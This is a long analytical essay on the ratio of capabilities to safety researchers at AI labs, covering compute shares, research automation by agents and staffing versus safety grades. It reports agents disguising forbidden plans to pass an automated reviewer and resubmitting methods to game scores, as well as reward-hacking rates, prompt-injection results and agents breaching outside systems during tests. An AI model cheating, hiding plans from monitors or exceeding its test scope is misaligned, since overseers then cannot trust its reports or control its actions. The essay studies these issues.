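One week's data could easily mislead, because a large training run would lower safety's share while it lasted and a big round of safety tests before a release would raise it. The split of compute between research and serving customers also changes quickly. Gan reports Epoch AI estimates that research and development took about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half of its compute in 2025. If safety had received 6% of research compute in both years, its share of the total would have fallen from 4.5% to 3% without any change in the split between safety and capabilities research.

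Anthropic's accounts aren't designed to show how much compute goes to safety research either. Its filing describes compute as a single pool that the company assesses "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It commits them to internal controls and outside audits but, as Gan points out, sets aside no compute for safety research.

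### Minimum shares and how to check them

The AI Futures Project suggests that the American government could set minimum shares for how AI companies use their compute. In its example, a company would use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. The company could also donate the safety compute to outside non-profits.

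These floors would greatly slow progress. If capability research got 5% of compute instead of 50%, the 18-month period would stretch to about 33 months under Gan's formula. The AI Futures Project assumes that some safety work would also advance capabilities, by as much as another 5% of compute would. Under the same formula, that shortens the 33 months to about 28.

The proposal would require companies to publish what they do with the safety compute. A company that used it for capabilities research would pay for all the chips and have to share the results with its rivals. Auditors would check that the company had published its code and results, which is much easier than having a regulator judge whether each experiment counts as safety research.

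A company may not want to test its best model in an experiment if the published code would reveal how the model works, so it might use a weaker model and learn less. The AI Futures Project would therefore allow approved exceptions to publication and let researchers appeal to auditors who can see the full records. It would start with a floor of about 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies used all of it for capabilities. It would raise the floor towards 25% only once the system seemed to produce safety progress without too much capability progress.

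The floor for customers also needs to be enforced. A company could sell compute to an outside firm, have that firm use its model to generate training data, and buy the data back. It could also train on customer conversations. The proposal would ban both practices and rely on auditors with wide access to the companies and on protection for whistleblowers.

The AI Futures Project doesn't regard fixed shares as ideal, because they slow progress most early in the period. It would prefer to gain time later, when the systems are more dangerous and can also help more with safety research. Gan advises spending safety compute early, and much of the disagreement comes from his assumption that a month of safety research is equally productive throughout. By his calculation, productivity would have to rise more than threefold over the period before it could make sense for safety's share to grow relative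 to customers'. Nobody has measured whether better models help safety researchers that much.

The group prefers a limit on each company's risk, such as 1% a month, assessed by outside experts. According to Gan, a regulator enforcing minimum shares would have to observe how companies classify their compute and what safety research they publish, while one enforcing a risk limit would have to observe the hazard itself, which no instrument can measure. Minimum shares are easier to enforce, but the risk then depends on how productive safety research turns out to be.

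When a regulator sets the shares of compute for safety and capability, spillover from safety compute into capability can matter more than uncertainty about how productive safety research is. Gan tests fixed shares chosen by a regulator who doesn't know how safety research works. If safety compute doesn't also advance capability, a cautious choice leaves the risk within 0.15 percentage points of the best choice possible with full knowledge, for the same 11.5% cost to customers. If each unit of safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability compute does, the gap can reach 5.9 percentage points. An auditor who could measure this spillover would therefore help the regulator choose better shares, even without knowing how productive safety research is.

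## What does the ratio mean once AI systems do much of the research?

Once AI agents do most of the research, the ratio depends much more on how labs divide those agents between capabilities and safety than on how many people work on each. This assumes that agents can do safety research with little human help. They can already do some of it when a benchmark can score the results, but they have done badly when someone has to judge what a good answer would look like.

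### How far automation has gone

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, gives figures on how much of the company's research its model Claude carries out. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI does none of the work, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI does at least large portions of a task under close direction, and none was at AL5. About 30,000 agents were running at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

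These figures are self-reported. Anthropic derived the 26% from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. The share of work that Claude leads also doesn't measure how much it contributes to progress. An agent might clean up a thousand data files while a person spends an afternoon deciding which model to train next, and that decision may contribute more.

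OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. That claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements too. The company hopes to have a full AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

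METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times, and its very uncertain estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. Anthropic staff said they still used the models mostly as assistants.

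Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. METR also warned that its measure covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Companies can also understate how far automation has gone. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

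### Counting agents as researchers

A headcount leaves out all of this work. Effective research labour includes it by adding the work of agents to the work of people. If agents do as much in a year as 5,000 researchers would, they count as 5,000 researchers. When A is the total work of the agents in these units and f is the share that goes to safety:

effective ratio = (C + (1 − f) × A) ÷ (S + f × A)

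Suppose a field has 60,000 capabilities researchers and 600 safety researchers, a ratio of 100 to 1. Labs then add agents that do the work of 100,000 researchers, and divide them 10 to 1 between capabilities and safety because they divide their compute that way. Capabilities research gains the equivalent of about 90,900 people and safety research about 9,100, so the effective ratio falls to about 16 to 1. If the agents do the work of 1,000,000 researchers, it falls to about 11 to 1. The table shows the same field with other splits.

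| Safety's share of agent work | No agents | Agents worth 10,000 researchers | Worth 100,000 | Worth 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (199 to 1) | 100 | 108 | 145 | 188 |
| 6% (about 16 to 1) | 100 | 58 | 23 | 17 |
| 9.1% (10 to 1) | 100 | 46 | 16 | 11 |
| 12% (about 7 to 1) | 100 | 38 | 12 | 8 |

In each row, the effective ratio moves towards the agents' ratio, whatever the human headcounts were. The effective ratio is an average of the human and agent ratios, weighted by how much safety work people and agents each do. Since so few people work on safety, the agents' ratio soon dominates that average. At a 10 to 1 split, agents equivalent to only 6,600 researchers would double the safety workforce and add a tenth to the capabilities workforce, bringing the ratio down to 55 to 1. But the ratio gets worse if labs give safety a smaller share of agents than it has of people, as in the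 top row.

Anthropic's figures allow a rough calculation for one lab. In the July week when safety received about 6% of the company's research compute, it received about 12% of the compute for AI-driven research. Suppose that each of the 30,000 agents does a tenth of a researcher's work (an invented figure) and that 12% of them work on safety. The agents then add the equivalent of 360 safety researchers and 2,640 capabilities researchers. With about 840 human capabilities researchers, the middle of the earlier estimate, the company's ratio without agents is 7 to 1 by Glass.ai's count of safety staff and 21 to 1 by McAleese's. With agents, the ratios are about 7 to 1 and 9 to 1, so the disagreement over who counts as safety staff would hardly matter.

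The ratio would depend heavily on what counts as a safety agent. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the 6% and 12% as compute for safety monitoring, while Mint describes both figures as safety work in general. If much of that compute runs the filters that check what other agents are doing, less than 12% goes to safety research, and the effective ratio of capabilities to safety research is higher.

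Nobody knows how many human researchers the 30,000 agents are equivalent to. In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but METR gave these answers very little weight. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company for relying on a staff survey, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

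Working backwards from the speed of progress isn't much better. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast for AI progress to double. Anthropic had estimated that they would have to work about 40 times as fast, roughly ten times the speed-up it was seeing at the time. For a lab with 1,000 researchers, agents that doubled progress would therefore be doing the work of another 4,000 people by one estimate and 39,000 by the other. But the effective ratio isn't very sensitive to this number once there are many agents. In the table's 10 to 1 row, raising it from 100,000 to 1,000,000 only lowers the ratio from 16 to 11.

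### Can automation lock in a lag?

A more pessimistic argument is that automation could preserve whatever lag safety research has when automation begins. AI may take over most research before either capabilities or safety research reaches its goal. If AI then speeds up both equally, safety research that was going to finish second still will. It can overtake capabilities research only if AI speeds it up more.

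In the earlier example, 10,000 capabilities researchers have 100,000 person-years of work left and finish in ten years, while 100 safety researchers have 2,000 left and finish in 20. If AI makes everyone ten times as productive, capabilities research finishes in one year and safety research in two, so safety still finishes second.

With automation, however, capabilities work would have to pause for only one year, rather than ten, for safety to catch up, provided that safety researchers could keep using the agents. Automation also would not change the order if safety were ahead. If safety needed only 900 person-years of work, it would finish first with or without automation.

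The argument depends heavily on the idea that AI multiplies the work of people already in each field. If agents can work as researchers themselves, labs can assign them to either field. If the labs in the same example add agents worth 100,000 researchers and put ten times as many on capabilities as on safety, capabilities research still takes about a year. Safety research now has the equivalent of about 9,200 researchers instead of 100, so it finishes in 11 or 12 weeks. That is about nine months before capabilities research finishes, instead of ten years after.

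Believers in the lock-in reply that labs that cared enough to make this change would already be spending more on safety. They add that several labs will probably automate research at about the same time, so the labs that hold most of the research capacity would all have to give safety a large share. A careful lab could also fall behind, because a lab that puts its agents on capabilities soon has better agents to speed up its next round of research, while safety results do less to speed up later safety work.

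The reply about spending is probably too pessimistic. Anthropic gave safety twice as large a share of compute in AI-driven research as in its research overall, although this figure covers only one week at the lab with the strongest reputation for safety. The point about competition is harder to answer, and labs may need an agreement to address it. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs adopt common limits on capability and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Capabilities research would then have to wait for safety research, however fast the agents worked.

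Pachocki wanted to base the limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any further training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded for Anthropic by publishing the company's own figures, but warned that the measure has drawbacks. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A lab could therefore stay within a limit on loss while its models became much better at research.

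### Why the speed-up may be unequal

AI systems may speed up capabilities research more than safety research because capabilities results are easier to score. An agent can try a hundred changes to a training program overnight and keep whichever gives the best model. It can't use the same method to find out whether a model would behave well in an untested situation, because no score exists for that.

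Safety may also need more human checking. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people reviewing code have become the bottleneck at Anthropic, because Claude writes it so quickly. The company described this as an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about speeding up only part of a job. If people still have to do a share h of the work, and AI does the rest m times as fast, then:

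speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ m)

Suppose people have to do 5% of capabilities research and 20% of safety research, and AI does the rest ten times as fast. Capabilities research then speeds up 6.9 times and safety research 3.6 times, so a ratio of 100 to 1 in the number of researchers becomes a ratio of about 193 to 1 in the pace of research. If AI did its part instantly, capabilities research would speed up 20 times and safety research 5 times, and the ratio in pace would be 400 to 1.

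The hypothetical field above also started at 100 to 1, but its effective ratio fell towards 10 to 1. The two cases differ in whether agents can replace safety researchers. If they can, the effective ratio depends on how agents are divided between capabilities and safety work. If a person must check every safety result, the number of people qualified to do so limits the whole field, and human headcount matters more than it did before automation.

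People already check only a tiny part of what agents do. Anthropic's offline monitor flags about 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated review, and around 50 of these reach a human. That may be enough to catch an agent that attacks a server, but 50 records a week is too few to check a field's research.

The speed-up could also favour safety. If progress in capabilities comes mostly from larger training runs, extra research labour won't help much without more chips, while agents could help with a shortage of good ideas in safety. But engineering work by agents might let labs get far more out of the chips they have. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop capabilities from advancing over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

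*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics to track the effects of automation, including whether it speeds up capabilities more than safety. METR's estimate covers only capabilities. Until someone makes a similar estimate for safety research, the lock-in argument's main assumption remains a guess.

### Agents against ten alignment failures

The best evidence that agents can do useful safety research is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The researchers asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, obeying disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user instead of telling the truth).

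For each failure, agents first surveyed earlier research. Five more agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one proposed a training method, wrote a short paper on it, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agent posted it on a forum that the other four could read. Agents couldn't copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions.

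Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect one it closed. Raising a model from 40% to 70%, for example, closes half of the gap. They combined the scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is low if a method does badly on any one of them. Closing 64% of the gap on one benchmark and 1% on another would give 8%, compared with about 33% for an ordinary average. They also excluded any method that clearly made the model worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

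On all ten failures, the top method beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and reduced the bad behaviour in almost all of the longer conversations that tested for it. This is much better than only improving a test score, which an agent could do by teaching the model quirks of the test.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety wrote 30 proposals covering seven of the failures. Each person had published on at least one of them and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for that long would cost roughly $130 at about $4 an hour each, not counting the chips, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of a researcher's time. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't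 improve their results.

The contest favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues admit. People submitted one version of each idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents could learn from every attempt. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, compared with about four human ideas per failure. Because the scores are noisy, the best of 150 will reflect some luck. The study shows that agents can easily search through many methods, but it doesn't show that they have better ideas than people.

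In a further experiment, closer to what the labs hope to do, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, it raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full alignment training. Two of the three researchers have ties to Anthropic, Kirchner as an employee and Chen through its fellowship programme, so an outside replication would be valuable.

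Most of the study's success depended on fast, automatic scoring. At 30 minutes per attempt, five agents can train 150 models in 15 hours. But some failures may appear only after an agent has worked on a task for days, and if each attempt took two days, the same search would take 60 days. Chen and colleagues expect slow feedback to hold back alignment research more than capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get. They didn't test whether the improvements would survive heavy training on other tasks. The agents would also have no score to improve if a failure had no benchmark.

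### Research without a score

The same model did much worse when it had to decide for itself what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Opus 4.8 agents the central questions from two unpublished conference papers. One was about how far people can control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data has changed. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use for each project and extra computing power for experiments. The papers' human authors then reviewed the results.

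The agents' two papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and fixing broken machines, and their first ideas resembled those of the human researchers. But the agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five.

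AI reviewers also pointed out many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Neither agent used even half of its budget for the model. A second system, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways on one of the questions.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Anthropic has also released stronger models since then, so newer agents may do better. Still, the difference between these results and those of Chen and colleagues fits the idea that agents are good at improving a score but poor at choosing what to measure. Kirgis and colleagues point out that nobody knows how much frontier AI development needs open-ended research. If capabilities research needs less of it than safety research does, the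 same agents will widen the gap between the two fields.

### Mistakes that nobody catches

Safety research that looks convincing but is wrong can do more harm than a rejected paper, which people know has failed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that even if AI agents don't sabotage the work, automated research could contain systematic errors that both people and agents miss, because important parts of alignment research are hard to supervise. A lab could then release a dangerous system while sincerely believing it was safe.

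Extra AI agents may not help catch flaws in research. If 100 researchers each had an independent 10% chance of spotting a flaw, the chance that all of them missed it would be less than 1 in 30,000. But 100 copies of one model may share a blind spot, so if one misses the flaw, the others probably will too. Counting the copies as 100 researchers greatly exaggerates how well they check each other.

The agents may also mislead people. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. None of these attempts produced a method that the study reported, but the agents made little effort to avoid detection, and the count includes only cheating that the monitor detected.

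In Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research explains that training can reward models for not pointing out problems in their own work. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is more hopeful. He thinks that instead of aligning a superhuman system themselves, researchers can take on the much easier task of building a model that matches them at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves.

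Measures of effective research labour have to allow for any difference in quality between agents' safety work and their capabilities work. Suppose an agent's safety work is worth only a quarter as much as the same amount of human work, because people have to redo or discard much of it, while its capabilities work keeps its full value. If ten agents work on capabilities for every one on safety, the effective ratio then approaches 40 to 1. Labs could estimate this loss of value by planting known errors in safety studies and comparing how many the agents and experienced researchers find. This would miss the kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

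## Does a worse ratio go with greater danger?

Public data can't show whether labs with more capabilities researchers per safety researcher are more dangerous. xAI, which seems to have hardly any safety staff, does badly on most measures. But there are very few labs to compare, and the best-known incidents of 2026 involved the two labs with the highest safety grades.

### Staffing and safety grades

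One possible test compares each lab's staffing with an independent judgement of its safety. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine AI companies in six areas, including risk assessment and whistleblower protection. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, averaged the grades on the American scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

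The staffing figures are much less reliable. Olson's column gives a separate Glass.ai count only for Anthropic, at 119 people. Mentat's anonymous summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, puts OpenAI's safety staff at about 200 and xAI's at two or three, both without a source. If both numbers are consistent with Glass.ai's total of 373, about 50 people are left for Google DeepMind. The table uses the earlier estimates of total staff in March 2026: 3,000 at Anthropic, 4,500 at OpenAI and 4,000 at DeepMind.

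| Lab | Grade and score | Other staff per safety researcher, McAleese's count | Other staff per safety worker, broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | about 74 | about 24 |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | about 300 | about 22 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | about 130 | about 80 |
| xAI | F (0.65) | no safety researchers counted | two or three safety staff in total |

Among the four labs, the better-staffed ones tend to have better grades. The correlation between the labs' rankings by grade and by staffing is 0.8 on either count, where 1 would be a perfect match. But four of the 24 possible ways to rank four labs match the grades at least this well, so chance alone would produce such a result one time in six. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study would need about 29 labs to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

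The grades also depend partly on staffing. The panel found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and told the company to build one, so staffing probably contributed to its F. Anthropic and OpenAI both got a D+ in existential safety, which covers preparation for extreme risks, although by McAleese's count OpenAI has four times as many other staff per safety researcher as Anthropic.

Openness may explain the grades as well as staffing does. Five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, and they took the top five places. If answering had nothing to do with the grades, the chance of this would be one in 126. Answering was one of the 37 things the panel considered, and the institute admits that it is hard to tell poor disclosure from poor safety. xAI had answered before but did not this time. Its score fell from 1.17 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025),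 published in December, to 0.65, and some of that fall may be because it didn't answer.

Safety's share of published research is also hard to compare between labs. Readers of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* pointed out that the analysis seemed to miss safety posts that Anthropic publishes only on a separate website. They also noted that DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to Gemini, its main language model, which lowers the share of its research that counts as safety.

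### The same tests for every lab

Running identical tests on every lab's models avoids some of these problems. The safety company Gray Swan does this with 17 benchmarks, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives some of the results. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time and two Anthropic models 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

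When we rank the labs by these rates, the ranking has a correlation of 0.8 with the broad staff count but zero with McAleese's count. Whether staffing appears to matter therefore depends on which definition we use.

A lab's results also depend on which test and model are chosen. Google DeepMind had the worst reward-hacking result of the four labs, but its Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon were the best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in something the model reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time against Argon and 2.5% against Carbon. The reward-hacking result came from a Flash model, part of Google's line of faster, cheaper models, so it may be a poor guide to the lab's best work.

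### What disclosed incidents can tell us

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test of their hacking ability. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly. OpenAI and Anthropic have the highest grades in the index, and Anthropic has the best ratio by McAleese's count. Taken at face value, the incidents suggest that hiring safety staff makes a lab more dangerous.

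A better explanation is that the number of disclosed incidents depends on several things besides how safe a lab is:

disclosed incidents = agent activity × incidents per unit of activity × share noticed × share disclosed

Suppose a careful lab has ten incidents a year, notices eight and publishes all eight, while a careless lab has 40, notices eight and publishes two. The careful lab looks four times worse because it publishes four times as many incidents, even though it has only a quarter as many. Safety staff may well reduce the rate of incidents, but they also make a lab more likely to notice them. Even then, noticing them can take time. Anthropic's disclosure at the end of July covered tests going back to April.

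Differences in activity also distort the comparison. A lab with ten times as many agents and half as many incidents per agent would have five times as many incidents. A lab that never tests its models' hacking ability can't have a break-in during such a test, but its customers may discover that ability before the lab does.

Labs also differ in how much they disclose about their models. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports on an index by researchers at Stanford and other universities that scores companies' disclosure out of 100. xAI scored 14, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were in the middle of the ranking. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the researchers changed their criteria between the two years. When a company discloses as little as xAI, a lack of reported incidents is weak evidence that it had none.

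### Comparing one year with another

Safety's share of conference papers rose steeply between 2020 and 2025, but serious incidents increased too. The Future of Life Institute says real-world harm escalated sharply in the first half of 2026, including a growing number of lawsuits that blame chatbots for users' deaths.

This doesn't show that safety research fails, because AI became far more capable and more widely used over the same period. In 2020, no lab had agents that could break into a company's network. Suppose these changes alone would have multiplied incidents by eight, and safety research prevented half of them. Incidents would still quadruple while safety's share of papers rose, and someone who looked only at those two trends might conclude that the research was useless.

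Someone else could use the same incidents to argue that a worse ratio brings more danger, since the headcount ratio at the frontier labs probably got worse over those years. Neither argument is sound, because almost anything that has grown steadily since 2020, such as the labs' electricity use, would correlate with the number of incidents.

A fair comparison would hold capability fixed. Researchers could apply safety methods from 2023 to one copy of an old model and methods from 2026 to another, then give both copies the same tests. That would measure progress in safety methods, but it wouldn't show how much of that progress came from having more researchers.

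### When danger changes the ratio

Danger can also change the ratio. When AI looks more threatening, more people go into safety research, which lowers the ratio across the field. At a single lab the ratio can rise instead, because people who care about safety may leave a company they think is reckless.

Fortune (2024) described Jan Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic, where he took much the same job, as a sign that researchers will leave a company they think is on a dangerous path. Suppose a lab with 1,000 capabilities researchers and 50 safety researchers loses ten of the 50 to a rival with 300 and 30. The first lab's ratio rises from 20 to 1 to 25 to 1, and the rival's falls from 10 to 1 to 7.5 to 1, while their combined ratio stays the same. If the ten left because they feared where the first lab was heading, its worse ratio would be a result of those fears as well as a possible cause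 of future trouble.

A symptom can still be a useful warning. But people leave for many reasons, and they leave labs with good reputations too. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit within about a week. According to Mint, they included Mrinank Sharma, who ran Anthropic's safeguards research team and wrote of constant pressure "to set aside what matters most".

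Worried capabilities researchers can also quit, which improves the ratio. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reports that xAI lost half of its founders and quotes a former employee who claimed there was "zero safety whatsoever" at the company. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said some of the departures were part of a restructuring. If 20 capabilities researchers leave a lab because they find it reckless, and its few safety staff all stay, the lab's ratio improves even though the departures are a warning about the lab.

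### How hospitals tested a staffing ratio

A staffing ratio can be tested by comparing it with outcomes, as researchers have done in medicine. In a study published in 2002, Linda Aiken and her colleagues compared nurse staffing with deaths among more than 230,000 surgical patients at 168 Pennsylvania hospitals. They surveyed nurses about how many patients each cared for and used hospital records to identify deaths within 30 days. After they adjusted for differences between patients and between hospitals, each extra patient per nurse was associated with 7% higher odds of death. At that rate, the odds would be about 31% higher at a hospital with eight patients per nurse than at one with four.

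The study compared hospitals at one time instead of changing their staffing, so it can't prove that more nurses would have saved lives. Hospitals that hire more nurses may be better run in other ways. Still, it included dozens of times as many institutions as any comparison of frontier labs could. It also measured deaths, which every hospital records and can't easily omit, and nobody has to decide whether a death counts as an incident.

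Unlike a nurse, who helps the patients on her own ward, a safety researcher can publish a method that every lab then uses. If Anthropic's researchers found a way to stop models from lying and shared it, xAI's models could become more honest without xAI hiring anyone. Safety research could therefore work very well even if each lab's own ratio did not predict how dangerous its models were.

Older industries may also show how accidents affect staffing. Mint notes that aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals built up their safety systems over decades, often after catastrophic failures. If an airline doubles its inspectors after a crash, a study that compares inspectors with past crashes will find that airlines with more inspectors have had more accidents. To avoid mistaking the extra inspectors for a cause of the accidents, the study would have to compare staffing in one year with accidents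 in later years.

### Hopeful and sceptical readings

Even if a worse ratio went with greater danger, people would still disagree about what it means. The usual interpretation is that safety is neglected, so the risk is high. But one reader of Aschenbrenner's post saw the ratio of 100,000 to 300 as the reason to still have hope, because humanity hadn't yet tried to solve alignment.

The argument makes some sense, because failure after a small effort is only weak evidence that a problem is hard. Suppose there is a 50% chance that ordinary research can solve alignment, and that if it can, the work done so far had a 20% chance of succeeding. The lack of success should then lower our estimate that alignment is solvable this way from 50% to only about 44%. If people had made ten such efforts, each with an independent 20% chance, and all had failed, the estimate should fall to about 10%.

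This reading is compatible with the alarming one. A house without smoke alarms is dangerous, and a few cheap alarms would make it much safer. The two sides disagree about whether more people would solve the problem in time. Another reader of Aschenbrenner's post argued that a capabilities researcher needs only one method that works, while a safety researcher has to find every way a system could go wrong. If so, safety could remain very hard no matter how many people worked on it.

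Improving the ratio also depends on newcomers finding jobs. Someone who had left a technology job to do alignment research wrote that it was difficult to get funding or a position, even with a good record. Another had applied to a DeepMind safety team that had only a few openings. If a lack of jobs is the bottleneck, having many potential recruits won't improve the ratio until labs or funders create more positions.

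Some computer scientists who doubt that AI threatens human survival think the ratio counts the wrong people. They believe AI mainly amplifies existing dangers, such as pandemics and cyberattacks, and that society should defend against those dangers directly. If they are right, people the ratio leaves out, such as an epidemiologist who detects outbreaks early or an engineer who secures a hospital's computers, may do more good than another alignment researcher.

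The July break-in by OpenAI's agents gives this view some support, because defenders at the company they attacked knew about the attack before OpenAI knew it was involved. The company disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

But this view isn't very reassuring either, because the outside defences are weak too. A 2019 report from a board convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that adequate pandemic preparation would cost only $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. At least 11 high-level panels have recommended ways to prepare since the 2009 swine flu pandemic, but governments haven't carried out most of their advice. Outside defences would also help less if AI systems could find new weaknesses faster than people could fix them. The sceptics think such fears are overblown,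 and counting researchers can't settle that dispute.

The ratio also leaves out people who put pressure on the labs. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that journalists, advocates and employees who object have achieved a remarkable amount with little effort, partly because companies fear losing staff. His example of what they should expose is a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated. Under the draft, an order to stop training a dangerous model would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its whole case again. If Wiblin's account is right, a lab with a comparatively good ratio was pushing for a rule that would make dangerous training harder to stop.

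### How a lab could improve its figure

If regulators or customers judged labs by the ratio, a lab could improve its figure without moving staff into a safety department, by counting part of everyone's time as safety work. If Anthropic had 3,000 employees and claimed that everyone outside the 119 safety workers counted by Glass.ai spent a tenth of their time on safety, it would add the equivalent of about 288 full-time safety workers. Its figure would fall from 24 other staff per safety worker to about 6, although nobody's work had changed.

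A lab could also reduce the number of people it counts outside safety. If it were judged by its total staff, it could improve its ratio immediately by moving its salespeople into a subsidiary. If it were judged by its capabilities researchers, it could replace some of them with outside contractors. It could also add trainees on short contracts to its safety count.

An audit would have to look at what people do instead of their job titles. The survey for the safety index is a good starting point. It asks how many full-time-equivalent technical staff work on each safety team, counts each person only once, and asks companies to separate immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks, from longer-term research. Only the Chinese company Z.ai gave a number, "10+". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta listed teams without giving their sizes.

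Auditors could include contractors and trainees on both sides of the ratio and check work records against a written definition of safety research. Suppose a lab has 2,000 researchers and says that 200 of them work on safety, a ratio of 9 to 1. Auditors examine all 200 and find that only 120 mainly do safety research. They also check a random sample of 300 of the other 1,800 and find six who mainly do safety research, which suggests about 36 among the 1,800. The corrected total is about 156, and the ratio is about 12 to 1. Because the sample is small, the true ratio could be anywhere between about 9 to 1 and 14 to 1, but a larger sample would narrow the range.

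This audit would make relabelling difficult, but a lab could still hire people to do safety research that nobody uses. The auditors would also need to check whether safety staff can delay or stop a release, because ten researchers with that power may protect the public better than 100 whose advice executives can ignore. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override the company's safety advisory group, and reports that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of its executives. Former lab employees told Mint's columnist that they had rarely seen safety concerns hold back a model.
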